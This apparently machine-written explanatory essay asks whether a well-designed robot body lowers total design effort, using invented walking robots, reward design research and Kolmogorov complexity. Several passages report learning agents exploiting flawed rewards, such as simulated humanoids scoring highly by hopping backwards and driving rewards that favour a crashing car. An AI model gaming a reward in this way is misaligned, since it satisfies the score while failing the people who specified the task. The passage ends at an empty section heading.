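# Measuring the total design effort in an embodied learning agent: body, sensors, priors and reward

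## What a designer has to specify, and whether a body saves work

An embodied learning agent is a robot or simulated animal that acts on its surroundings through a body and improves at a task with practice. Before practice begins, a designer has to specify the agent's shape, what it can sense, what its learning program assumes, and what counts as success. Roboticists have long known that a good body makes the rest of the design easier. Some walking machines have legs so well proportioned that they need no control program. It is less clear whether such a body reduces the total design effort or only shifts the same effort from code to springs and foot shapes.

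The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a score. At each time step *t*, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, then receives a new observation and a number R(t), the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximize one quantity, which *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* defines as the expected value of R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + … . The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The agent may still accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. It will also pursue whatever earns reward, including things the designer never meant to encourage.

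### The four parts of a design

From here on, "design" means everything the designer fixes before learning starts: the body, sensors, priors and reward. The example will be Robot A, a hypothetical two-legged robot that has to learn to walk across a level floor.

Robot A's body, or morphology, is its shape, materials, joints and actuators. The robot has two stiff legs with a motor at each hip, knee and ankle. Its sensors measure the angle of every joint and the tilt of the trunk. Its reward function scores what happens, adding points for forward speed and subtracting them for falling, wasted energy, jerky motion and dragging toes.

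A prior, or inductive bias, is any built-in assumption that makes a learner favour some solutions before it sees data. Robot A's program, for example, might assume that the left leg repeats the right leg's movement half a stride later. Every learner needs some priors, because data alone can't determine what to do in situations the data don't cover. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) describes a range from strong priors, which let a robot learn quickly from little data but do only a narrow job, to weak priors, which make it more flexible but require far more data.

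Roy and colleagues also treat the body as a design decision, and they point out that a body can encode an inductive bias. A knee that cannot bend backwards excludes the same gaits as a line of code that forbids them. Because the designer can put this constraint in either the body or the program, it makes sense to measure the total design effort and not only the program's length.

Robot B, also hypothetical, does the same job with a different body. It has springy legs, curved feet and motors only at the hips, and its reward function covers only forward speed and falling. This reward function is shorter than Robot A's, but the designer had to choose the springs and the curve of the feet.

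### Specification complexity and design effort

"Work" here can mean either specification complexity or design effort. Specification complexity is how much somebody has to state to determine the finished design. Design effort is the work spent arriving at that design, including failed attempts. If one team reaches a certain robot in a week and another reaches an identical robot in a year, the specification complexity is the same but the design effort differs.

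The length of a specification doesn't always reflect the work that went into it. A designer may spend months arriving at a one-line reward, after trying others that taught the robot unwanted behavior such as hopping or lying down. A drawing program, however, may take only a minute to generate a file of ten thousand coordinates for the surface of a foot.

The passive dynamic walker is a real machine that walks down a slope with no motors or controller, so its control program has length zero. But Pfeifer and Gomez report in *Interacting with the real world* that "a lot of attention" went into its shape and materials. Wide, specially shaped feet guide its sideways motion, soft heels reduce instability when a foot lands, and swinging arms counteract twisting and leaning. Even with this design, it walks only on slopes of certain angles.

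### The reduction claim and the conservation claim

Rolf Pfeifer's design principles, listed in his paper with Gomez, are the usual starting point for the view that a body can save work. "Cheap design" means keeping designs simple by using the physics of the agent's surroundings, as a wheeled robot exploits mostly flat ground. "Ecological balance" means that the sensors, motors and neural control should match one another in complexity, and that the task should be divided suitably between shape, materials and control. If the shape and materials are right, Pfeifer and Gomez write, "control will be much cheaper".

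Their robots support this claim as far as control goes. Stumpy, a machine of aluminium and oak with springy feet, has only two powered joints, yet it can walk forwards, move sideways and turn on the spot. The four-legged Puppy just swings its legs back and forth, and its springs, flexible spine and gravity turn this into a gait. Its designers also had to get details of the body right, such as hanging the battery on the spine, where its weight helps, and giving the feet the low friction against the ground that the gait needs.

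Simpler control reduces the work in one part of the design. The reduction claim is that a suitable body also lowers the total the designer must specify, even counting the body itself. The call for parsimonious designs suggests this, but neither the principles nor the robots come with a tally of the total.

The opposing view, the conservation claim, is that a suitable body leaves the total design effort roughly unchanged and only moves it between parts. The closest published remark is about computation, not design effort. Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2007), used "morphological computation" for processes that the body performs and that the brain would otherwise have to perform. Müller, a philosopher, and Hoffmann, a roboticist, noted in *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017) that this definition permits two readings. Either the right body reduces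 the total computation that a task requires, or the total stays constant and the body does some of it.

A constant total of computation differs from the conservation claim, because computation happens while the agent moves, whereas the designer has to state a specification beforehand. Müller and Hoffmann also offered the constant total only as a possible reading of the book's wording, and went on to criticise the whole idea of shifting computation into the body. No clear defender of the full conservation claim has been found, though one may exist. The claim still deserves attention because it underlies the obvious sceptical reply to any report of savings, which is that someone had to choose the springs.

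In an earlier paper, *Trade-offs in exploiting body morphology for control*, Hoffmann and Müller (2014) describe some of the drawbacks that a sceptic would mention. The number of possible solutions grows enormously when designers can choose the body as well as the controller. A complex, soft body may partly solve a task by itself and yet be hard to control, model, design and manufacture. Without a good model of the body, engineers have to build several bodies and test each one together with its controller, and the result may be useless on any other robot. Hoffmann and Müller call for an optimal balance between these trade-offs, but they do not argue that the losses are about as large as the gains, which the conservation claim requires.

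### Bodies that help without computing

Müller and Hoffmann argue that "offloading computation to the body" misdescribes most of the cases. On their strict account of computing, a physical system computes when a user encodes an abstract problem in its state, lets the system run, and decodes the answer. Nobody decodes an answer from a passive walker's legs, because the designer wants the walking itself. The legs would compute only if every physical process counted as computation, and then the word would no longer distinguish computing from anything else. The spinning governor that regulates a steam engine's speed is not a computer just because a computer could replace it.

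Their gecko example is harder to answer. A gecko climbs smooth walls because its feet make extremely close contact with the surface, through structures that range from whole toes down to tips less than 500 nanometres across. Without such feet it would fall off however large its brain, so the feet are not taking over a calculation that the brain would otherwise do.

Müller and Hoffmann class walkers and gecko feet as cases in which the body makes control easier. In other cases, such as the housefly's eye, the body makes perception easier. The fly judges distance from the way objects move across its eye, a calculation that involves the sine of an angle. Its light-sensitive cells sit closer together towards the front than at the sides, which compensates for the sine, so identical motion-detecting circuits work everywhere in the eye. Müller and Hoffmann accept that a body truly computes only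 in physical reservoir computing, where a network of springs or a soft silicone arm transforms an incoming signal and a trained readout extracts the result.

If they are right, walking is poorly described as a fixed amount of computation that moves between brain and body. A simpler controller does not imply that the body has taken over any computing, even where experiments measure how much simpler the controller is. The designer's effort is a separate matter. An artificial gecko foot may compute nothing, but its designer must still specify its structure at several scales.

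Miłkowski (2018), in *Morphological Computation*, agrees that a body does not compute just by making control easier, but he rejects the account of computing behind Müller and Hoffmann's argument. He considers it too permissive, because with enough freedom in labelling an object's states, one can make almost any object appear to run almost any simple program. He argues instead that the walker does not compute because it depends on particular physics. Nothing can replace gravity in a walker, whereas a thermostat still works if an engineer replaces the voltage in its signal with light in a fibre.

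Miłkowski adds that a body sometimes avoids computation altogether. A female cricket finds a mate by sound, using ears that are highly directional and respond mainly to frequencies between 4 and 5 kilohertz. A robot with an ordinary microphone, which picks up sound from 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz, would have to filter out most of its input. With a copy of the cricket's ear, neither the robot nor anything else has to do this filtering, so the total computation falls. The example doesn't establish how much a designer must state to specify the ear, and Miłkowski considers measuring a body's benefits precisely to be the difficult question.

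*The body is not there to compute* (Hoffmann, 2025), a commentary published in December, restates the case against a proposal by Pitti and colleagues to analyse and design bodies with information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty. Hoffmann repeats Inman Harvey's suggestion that the right name would be "morphological non-computation", and doubts that information theory would do much to help engineers design bodies or controllers. An animal usually has more ways of making a movement than it needs, and this makes it robust, so a measure that penalises redundancy could favour brittle robots. He would rather score performance on the task directly. One can accept his objection to information theory as a design guide and still count bits to compare two finished designs, but the objection suggests that the count may miss some of what makes a body good.

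### A reward that depends on the body

Most of this debate compares the body with the controller. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns most of the controller, and the designer writes the reward. Pfeifer and Gomez include a "value principle", the idea that an agent needs something that marks the results of its actions as good or bad, but they barely develop it. Such a signal can depend closely on the body, as hunger does.

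Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that animals find an outcome rewarding to the extent that it brings their internal state closer to a set point, the level at which the body does best. Let *hᵢ* be the present level of some internal quantity, such as glucose or temperature, and *sᵢ* its set point. The animal's drive D is its distance from all the set points together:

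D = (Σᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. *n* and *m* are free parameters, and when *n* > *m* > 1 the formula reproduces several known facts about appetite. In an invented example with energy as the only quantity, the set point is 100, *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, so the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A meal worth 20 units reduces the drive of an animal at 60 from 1,600 to 400, which gives a reward of 1,200. The same meal gives a reward of only 400 to an animal at 80, and −400 to an animal already at 100.

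The rule "keep energy near its set point" is hardly longer than Robot B's reward, but it leaves out a good deal that the agent needs. The agent must have a sensor for its internal energy, a value for the set point, a body that uses energy up, values for *n* and *m*, and a discount factor below 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also minimises discounted deviation from the set point. Without discounting, only the first and last states matter, so a route that passes close to starvation gets the same total reward as a safe one.

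For food, the model also needs an estimate of the food's value from taste and smell, because an animal finds food rewarding as it eats, long before digestion. The proof holds only if that estimate is unbiased. When Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus for very tasty food, their simulated animals ate more and settled above the set point.

Suppose the designer of Robot B replaces its reward with "keep the battery near its set point". Wasteful movements now reduce reward without a separate energy penalty. But a robot parked beside its charger can keep its battery full by standing still, so the designer also has to put the charger on the far side of the room. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution may have supplied the set points and exponents in animals. A robot's designer has to supply them, though the charge sensor may take no design effort if the battery comes with a gauge.

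### The dispute as a comparison of totals

Both claims compare two designs that do the same task equally well, since a robot may take less effort to design simply because it walks badly. T(A) is the total design effort that goes into Robot A, over all four parts, and T(B) is the total for Robot B, which has better legs. The reduction claim is that T(B) is smaller than T(A). The conservation claim is that the two are about equal, with more of T(B) in the body and less in the priors and reward. T(B) could also be larger, if the springs and feet take more effort to design than they save elsewhere. Neither claim allows for that, though the difficulties that Hoffmann and Müller describe make it quite possible.

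Whether a body saves work can depend on the unit used to measure total design effort, T. In an invented example, Robot A takes 40 lines to describe in body and sensors and 60 in priors and reward, while Robot B takes 65 and 15. The total falls from 100 lines to 80, which is consistent with the reduction claim. But if each robot took 300 hours, because Robot B's designer built and threw away eleven pairs of feet, the totals in hours are equal, which is consistent with the conservation claim.

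## Fixing what is compared: task, baseline and what counts as free

To find out whether T(B) is smaller than T(A), an analyst must first decide which task the robots do and in what conditions, how well they must do it, what both designers may use without adding to their totals, whether failed attempts count, and how to divide the effort of designing a body among the tasks it serves.

To show the effect of these choices, the table gives invented settings and working hours for two walking robots: Design A, which has stiff legs and the long reward, and Design B, which has springy legs and the short one. These fuller figures replace those in the illustration above. A setting is one number or option the designer has to choose, such as the stiffness of a spring or the size of the penalty for falling.

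| Part (all figures invented) | Design A: settings | Design A: hours | Design B: settings | Design B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 10 | 100 | 24 | 300 |
| Sensors | 4 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Priors (the learning program) | 6 | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| Reward | 20 | 300 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 500 | 37 | 420 |

The settings describe only the finished robots, whereas the hours also include everything the designers tried and gave up. Design B has 3 fewer settings than Design A and took 80 fewer hours. Its designer spent 200 more hours on the body, but 260 fewer on the reward and 20 fewer on the sensors.

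### The task and its conditions

Both robots have to walk across a level floor, but the analyst has to specify whether the floor may be wet or carpeted, whether the robot carries a load, and whether anybody bumps into it. Springs that suit one weight and speed may work poorly at others, just as the passive dynamic walker works only on certain slopes.

A change of conditions can reverse the ranking of two designs. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of making a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints move forwards as fast as possible. One was Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to turn joint positions and velocities into commands. The other moved every joint in a simple wave and ignored the sensors. An optimiser adjusted the size, offset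 and timing of the waves, fewer than 25 numbers in all. After a million time steps of practice each in simulation, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second there and the waves reached 0.55. On the real robot, SAC's jerky commands produced only 0.04 metres per second, while the waves produced 0.36.

The body was the same in both cases, so the experiment compares priors. Raffin and colleagues argue that even a little built-in knowledge, here that walking is rhythmic, reduces the need for careful reward design. They deliberately left out the usual remedies for SAC, such as randomizing the simulator during training or refining the reward. These might have made SAC walk well on the real robot, but the extra work would have been part of its design effort. In separate simulated tests, sensor faults did not affect the waves but random pushes did, because a robot that does not use its sensors cannot react.

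Roy and colleagues describe Fast Lightweight Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which gave every team the same flying vehicle but let each choose its sensors. The teams chose differently, and when they were tested in a range of environments, no set of sensors coped with every one. Testing in only one environment could have made one team's choice look like the best design.

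A narrow range of conditions favours a body designed for it, so the analyst should fix the range before either designer starts and base it on where the robots will work.

### How well both robots must walk

The analyst can set a pass mark, such as crossing ten metres at half a metre per second without falling in 19 trials out of 20, and count what each designer needed to reach it. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey of how experience with one task can speed up learning of another, discusses a similar measure called "time to threshold". It warns that the threshold may be arbitrary and that a method's apparent benefit depends on it. Trying several thresholds is more representative, but it produces a curve instead of a single number. Design B might take less work to reach a slow walk and Design A less to reach a fast one, in which case neither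 design takes less work at every threshold.

Many experiments instead give every method the same budget and compare the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) does this for systems in which a language model writes a reward function, tests it by training an agent, and revises it. Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they don't show how much less work the better method would need to match the worse one, which is what the dispute over bodies is about.

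The pass mark also has to be independent of both rewards, because otherwise Design A or Design B would be judged by its own reward. Even a benchmark's official reward can mislead. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched simulated humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the official reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written programs scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. A pass mark that accepts hopping as walking reduces the design effort for reasons unrelated to the body.

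### What both designers may use for free

No designer starts from nothing, so a comparison needs a baseline of things that both designs may use without adding to their measured design effort, such as the laws of physics, a simulator or a standard motor. A broader baseline leaves more earlier work out of the measurement.

Taylor and Stone face the same choice when an agent learns one task to prepare for another. If the aim is to learn a hard task sooner, they also count the time spent on the preparatory task. If the aim is to reuse knowledge the agent already has, they accept treating that time as a "sunk cost" and count only the new task. They prefer the full count when a person sets up the preparatory task on purpose. Most of the methods they survey assume that a person does this, but the evaluations still leave out the preparatory time.

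For robots, a broad baseline suits a company deciding what to build next, because the company can't recover effort that others have already put in. A narrow baseline better suits the dispute between the reduction and conservation claims, because work shifted from the designer to a supplier still has to be done. But a narrow baseline has no natural stopping point, since the spring maker relied on a steelmaker, who relied on centuries of metallurgy.

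Suppose Design B uses bought springs that took the supplier 200 hours to develop. If the analyst treats the springs as free, Design B takes 420 hours and Design A takes 500. If the analyst counts the supplier's hours, Design B takes 620 and Design A is ahead, although neither robot has changed. Design A comes out ahead whenever the analyst counts more than 80 of those hours.

The analyst also has to treat suppliers consistently. Design A has knee and ankle motors that Design B lacks, and somebody had to develop those too. Counting the development of the springs but not the motors is reasonable if the supplier made the springs for this robot alone and any designer can order the motors from a catalogue. If four customers buy the same springs, a quarter share of the 200 hours brings Design B's total to only 470, and it is ahead again. The count of settings has the same problem. The designer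 may have picked a spring by its part number, but the supplier chose the wire, the diameter and the number of coils. Counting just those three choices would eliminate Design B's lead in settings.

**Simulators.** Work that counts equally toward both designs cannot change which one took less effort. If the simulator took 1,000 hours to write and the analyst adds them to both designs, the totals become 1,500 and 1,420 hours. The difference is still 80 hours, but Design B's saving shrinks from 16% to about 5%. However, the two designs may not need the same simulator work. Roy and colleagues note that friction and the bending of soft materials are hard to simulate in real time. If somebody had to extend the simulator to handle springy legs, the analyst should count that work toward Design B alone.

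Anyone may copy open-source code, which is a good reason to treat it as free. Its default settings are less neutral, because they come from somebody's earlier tuning. Raffin and colleagues took the settings for their learning algorithms from the original papers, except on a swimming task, where they adjusted the discount factor. Borrowing settings is normal practice and saves a great deal of work. But if the defaults came from experiments on stiff-legged robots, Design A would start with tuning that Design B's designer would still have to do.

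**Pretrained models.** A pretrained model is a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Leaving its training out of the count makes sense when the model existed anyway and both designers could use it. Even then, the model can favour one design, because it may save the two designers different amounts of work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that rewards written by language models typically far surpass human-written ones, though its own raters found that high scores often went with odd behaviour. Suppose a language model cut the work on Design A's reward from 300 hours to 100, bringing Design A's total to 300 hours. Design B has only 40 hours of reward work to save, so its total would be at least 380.

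A designer who copies a cricket's ear or a gecko's foot benefits from a long period of evolution that took no human work. Measured in working hours, the design effort includes only studying the animal and making the copy. For specification complexity, the origin of the shape doesn't matter, because the designer still has to describe it. But if the baseline already includes the cricket, the designer need only write "the same ear".

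The conservation claim concerns the work a designer has to do, and evolution is not a designer in that sense. Copying an animal's body can therefore save work, though a defender of the claim could object that it saves nothing because evolution did the work. The objection does have some force, because even if copying saves a designer a lot of work, that doesn't show that an equally good body would take little work to design where there is no animal to copy.

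### Failed attempts and the published record

Failed attempts count towards design effort, since otherwise the measured effort of designing a reward would be little more than the time it takes to type. The argument against counting them is that they depend on skill and luck, so one team's hours are a poor guide to another's. Studies of many designers at work can reduce this problem.

Failures are easy to count when a computer does the searching. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, five rounds of ten candidate rewards, each tested with a million steps of training, use up a budget of 50 million steps, and each discarded candidate counts as much as the winner. The budget does not include the 24 configurations the researchers tried before settling on one of their two new methods. Whether to count those trials as failed attempts or as general research is again a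 choice of baseline.

Human designers rarely publish such a record. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail. It looked for four basic parts of the learning problem that a count of settings would have to include: the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a drive, and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers described all four thoroughly. For the other nine, Knox and his colleagues had to get the details from the authors.

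Eight author teams also told them how they had designed the reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They began with a weighted sum of several terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the car drove to their satisfaction. This is a small sample from one field, but the habit seems common elsewhere. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. An analyst working from published papers can therefore rarely count the settings in a design, let alone the attempts behind them.

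A reward can be fully described and still be faulty. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Ignoring discounting, they could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and the car that crashed scored higher under seven of those nine. In the journal version, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) also judged that all ten left out something that matters in driving, such as the passengers' experience, though they described this judgment as subjective. Counting the settings in a faulty reward would understate what a sound one requires.

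Trial and error also fits a reward to the set-up in which the designer tested it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on many reward functions in a small simulated world where an agent has to find food and water. The rewards that worked best with one learning algorithm or group of settings were often not the best with another, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated. The same may well be true when the body changes. If the analyst gave Design A's reward to the springy robot and it walked badly, the cause might be the reward rather than the springs. Each design therefore needs a reward tuned for it, and the hours spent tuning it count towards that design's total.

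### One body, several tasks

Suppose both robots must also learn to climb a ramp. If the same bodies and sensors will do, the designers pay for those only once. If each task needs as much work on priors and reward as walking did, the hours for *k* tasks are:

- Design A: 140 + 360*k*
- Design B, with free springs: 320 + 100*k*
- Design B, including the supplier's 200 hours: 520 + 100*k*

Even when the analyst counts the springs, as in the last line, Design B takes fewer hours than Design A for two tasks (720 against 860), though it takes more for walking alone (620 against 500).

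If both robots do the same set of tasks, the analyst can compare total hours for the whole set without dividing the hours spent on the body between tasks. That division is needed only to find the hours for walking alone. Splitting the body and sensor hours equally between the two tasks gives walking 430 hours in Design A and 360 in Design B, including the supplier's hours. Assigning them all to walking, the first task, gives 500 and 620. An equal split reflects that both tasks use the body. Assigning all the hours to the first task makes sense if the designer had to build the body for walking anyway and could not count on a second use.

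All this assumes that the springy robot can climb the ramp. Roy and colleagues complain that designers too often build robots for one environment, and that these robots fail immediately in a slightly different one. If the ramp required a new body, with new sensors and another 200 hours from the supplier, Design B would take 1,240 hours for the two tasks, against 860 for Design A. The analyst should therefore spread the design effort for a body only over tasks that the robot has done as well as its rival.

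## Measuring the length of the full description

The count of settings leaves out the drawings of the parts and the code of the learning program, and it gives a choice between two options the same weight as a choice among thousands. Description length measures all of these in bits. The analyst writes the whole design as a computer file from which another workshop could reproduce the robot, shortens the file as far as possible, and counts its bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no choice, so eight bits can specify any of 256 values. The total measures how complex the specification is rather than how much effort went into the design.

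### The shortest program that prints a design

The mathematical form of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s, and the standard textbook is by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008), a shorter account, uses a string of 10,000 ones as an example. Its complexity is low because a program to print it needs only a loop and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits to write. A record of 10,000 coin tosses usually has no pattern that a program could use to shorten it. Fewer than one in a million of these records have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the record itself.

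Parts of a robot usually fall between these extremes. A file that stores the surface of a foot as ten thousand 16-bit coordinates takes up 160,000 bits. If the surface is a piece of a cylinder, a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can calculate every coordinate from the radius, the width and the spacing of the points.

In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, Kolmogorov (1968) asked how much hereditary information it takes to reproduce a particular form of cockroach. He believed that his definition of information was in principle the correct one for this question, though he expected a reliable estimate to be difficult.

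Nobody can calculate K(x) in general, so statisticians use a related, practical method called minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), its principle is that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation. In Rissanen's first version, the description has two parts, a theory and the data encoded using that theory.

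Suppose a craftsman carved the foot by hand, so it only roughly follows a cylinder. The analyst can describe the cylinder in a few hundred bits and then list how far each coordinate departs from it. If the departures take 3 bits each, the total is a little over 30,000 bits. A flat plane would take fewer bits to describe but would leave larger departures, and a formula that reproduced every tool mark would be very long.

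In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald explains that practical MDL avoids an impossible search by using a language less expressive than a general programming language, simple enough that one can always calculate the length of the shortest description it allows. Such a language will miss some regularities. Grünwald also warns that the same theory can be long under one code and short under another, which makes the first part of the count, the length of the theory, arbitrary. The problem is worse for a robot, because almost all of its description falls in that first part, with no large set of measurements to outweigh it.

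### Encoding the two walkers

To apply this to Designs A and B, the analyst first fixes a language, including a list of standard parts and a grammar for joining them. The analyst then describes each design's structure by stating which parts the robot has, how they connect, what the sensors measure and which terms the reward contains. The numbers come next, and the analyst has to choose a finite precision for them because the exact stiffness of a spring, for example, could have endless decimal places. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) states this requirement for two-part codes in general. Finally, the analyst adds the drawings and the code, and compresses both designs' files with the same program.

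At 8 bits per setting, Design A's 40 settings take 320 bits and Design B's 37 take 296. Design B uses 112 more bits for the body, but 120 fewer for the reward and 16 fewer for the sensors, so its total is 24 bits lower. The 8-bit figure is only a convenience, since some settings need more exact values than others. One extra bit for each of Design B's 24 body settings would make the two totals equal.

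These figures don't include any drawings or code, which may be far longer. A learning program that compresses to 20 kilobytes takes 160,000 bits. If both robots use the same program, the analyst may move it into the baseline. But the drawings will differ, and describing that difference could easily take more bits than all the settings.

The final figure is an upper bound, since there might be a shorter description than the compressed file. The count must also include the instructions for decompressing the file, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out, unless the decompressor is part of the baseline for both designs.

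### Changing the language

Another analyst might encode the same robots in a different language. The invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant C such that, for every x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in the two languages. C depends on the languages but not on x. To see why, suppose the languages are Java and LISP, and somebody has written a translator in LISP that runs Java programs. Anyone with a short Java program for x can put the translator in front of it and obtain a LISP program for x. The complexity in LISP therefore exceeds the complexity in Java by at most the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the opposite bound, and C can be the length of the longer translator.

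Real interpreters give an idea of the size of C. *LISP with GC in 436 bytes* (Justine, 2021) presents a 436-byte (3,488-bit) LISP interpreter in machine code that runs on the original IBM PC. *This Wasm interpreter fits in a QR code* (purplesyringa) describes a 2,945-byte (23,560-bit) interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact format that many languages can compile to. Both programmers tried to make their interpreters as small as possible. Even in binary lambda calculus, a language with extremely short programs, an interpreter for the language itself takes 232 bits (Justine, 2022).

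Suppose C is 3,488. Changing the language could then lengthen one robot's description by up to 3,488 bits and shorten the other's by as much, so Design B's 24-bit lead could become anything from a 7,000-bit lead to a 6,952-bit deficit. For two similar robots, the lead would probably change much less, because most of the effect would be the same for both, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to construct a language that reverses which of two given strings has the shorter description.

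Kolmogorov was more optimistic. He expected estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* practically unambiguous. He also doubted that anyone could remove the remaining uncertainty without an openly arbitrary choice. An uncertainty of a few hundred bits is small for a novel, but too large for comparing two robots whose description lengths differ by 24 bits.

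C matters here even when the descriptions are long, because the dispute is about the difference between their lengths. If each robot takes a million bits and the difference is still 24 bits, then C, at 3,488 bits, is a tiny fraction of either total but about 145 times the difference. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) makes the usual reply that C may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings, which is true of the length of a single description but not of a difference this small.

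### Adding the parts

Testing the conservation claim also requires a rule for adding the parts. The conditional complexity K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x as free input. For a body and a reward, the chain rule is

K(body, reward) = K(body) + K(reward | body)

up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the complexities. A tighter version holds up to a constant. It replaces the last term with K(reward | body\*), where body\* is the shortest program that prints the description of the body. Grünwald and Vitányi note that the logarithmic term is unavoidable if the program receives only the description itself.

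The shortest program matters because it contains slightly more information than the description it prints. *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) explains that the program contains as much information as the description and the number K(body) together. No general method can calculate K(body) from the description. For a body with a complexity of about a million bits, K(body) takes about 20 bits to write, which is almost as much as Design B's lead.

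The same reward can have a short description given one body and a long one given another. Suppose Design A's reward penalises a leg joint for getting close to the end of its range. The hip, knee and ankle each have two mechanical stops, and the legs mirror each other, so the reward contains six threshold angles, or 48 bits at 8 bits each. The description of Design A's body already includes the angles of the six stops. Given that description, the reward only has to specify the margin to keep from every stop, which takes 8 bits. Design B's body has identical hips but no such stops at the knees and ankles. Given that body, the margin still determines the two hip thresholds, but the other four have to be written in full, so the same reward takes 40 bits, 8 for the margin and 32 for the four thresholds.

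Measured separately, Design A's stops and thresholds take a total of 96 bits. Measured together, they take 56, because the analyst no longer counts the same 40 bits twice. Adding separate measurements overstates the total whenever one part helps to predict another. For a whole design, the analyst can measure the body first, then add the bits needed to describe the sensors given the body, the priors given both, and the reward given all three.

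The order in which the parts are described changes how many bits each part appears to take, but not the total, apart from the small terms already mentioned. When the body comes first, Design A's stops take 48 bits and its thresholds take 8; when the reward comes first, these numbers are swapped. An analyst could therefore make bits appear to move from the reward to the body by changing the order, even though the robot stays the same. Anyone testing the conservation claim has to use the same order for both designs.

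The chain rule also assumes a fixed reward, whereas the reduction claim depends on a good body letting the designer write a shorter one. To test that claim, the analyst would have to train robots to find the shortest reward with which each body can reach the pass mark.

### Where the count fails

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. This second program would contain the original 1,000 bits, the number 10,000 and a few instructions, perhaps 1,200 bits in all. But by definition, no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print that string, so the first program can't exist.

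A compressor such as gzip gives a usable upper bound. Grünwald and Vitányi write that for many compressors this bound is close to the true complexity for most strings of interest, but the analyst can't tell how close it is for a particular robot. Gzip would barely shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program generates them, and it might also miss the formula behind a curved foot. If it detects the pattern in Design A's drawings but not the one in Design B's, Design A will look simpler compared with Design B than it really is.

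A further disadvantage, as Kolmogorov pointed out, is that his measure ignores how long a program must run. A short description can therefore leave out an enormous amount of search. Given a simulator and a pass mark, a short program could generate every design in order of length, train each one for a fixed time, and print the first that walks well enough. The program would be about the same length however intricate the winning design was, but it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

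Irrelevant detail also lengthens the description. Suppose Design A's trunk has a painted pattern of 10,000 small squares, each black or white at random. The pattern adds about 10,000 bits, over thirty times as many as all the settings, but has no effect on walking. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way of dividing the information in an object into regular structure and random remainder, but that division wouldn't separate what matters for walking from what doesn't. The regular structure would include neat stripes that do nothing, and the remainder could include irregular bumps on the sole of a foot that might give it its grip.

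If any pattern will do, the analyst can write "paint at random" and save nearly all of these bits. Grünwald and Vitányi suggest something similar for sending a picture of rain, where the sender states that it shows rain and the receiver places the drops. Somebody first has to judge that the exact pattern doesn't matter, so some measures count bits relative to a task.

A large code library can make the description of almost any design short. If the language includes a command that produces Design B, the description of Design B is just the name of that command. More generally, as *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes, for any given sequence there is a machine on which it has minimal complexity. Kolmogorov met the same problem when he considered the hereditary information of a cockroach. Picking out one form of life from all that exist or ever existed on earth would take at most about 100 bits, a figure he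 called "ridiculously low" as a measure of hereditary information.

The analyst can count the library's length, or put the library in the baseline and measure what each design adds to it. Even a shared library favors some designs over others. One full of stiff-legged robots, for example, will shorten the description of Design A more than that of Design B. The analyst should at least fix the library's contents before either designer starts, so that nobody can add a command that describes the finished robot.

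### Large differences and learned networks

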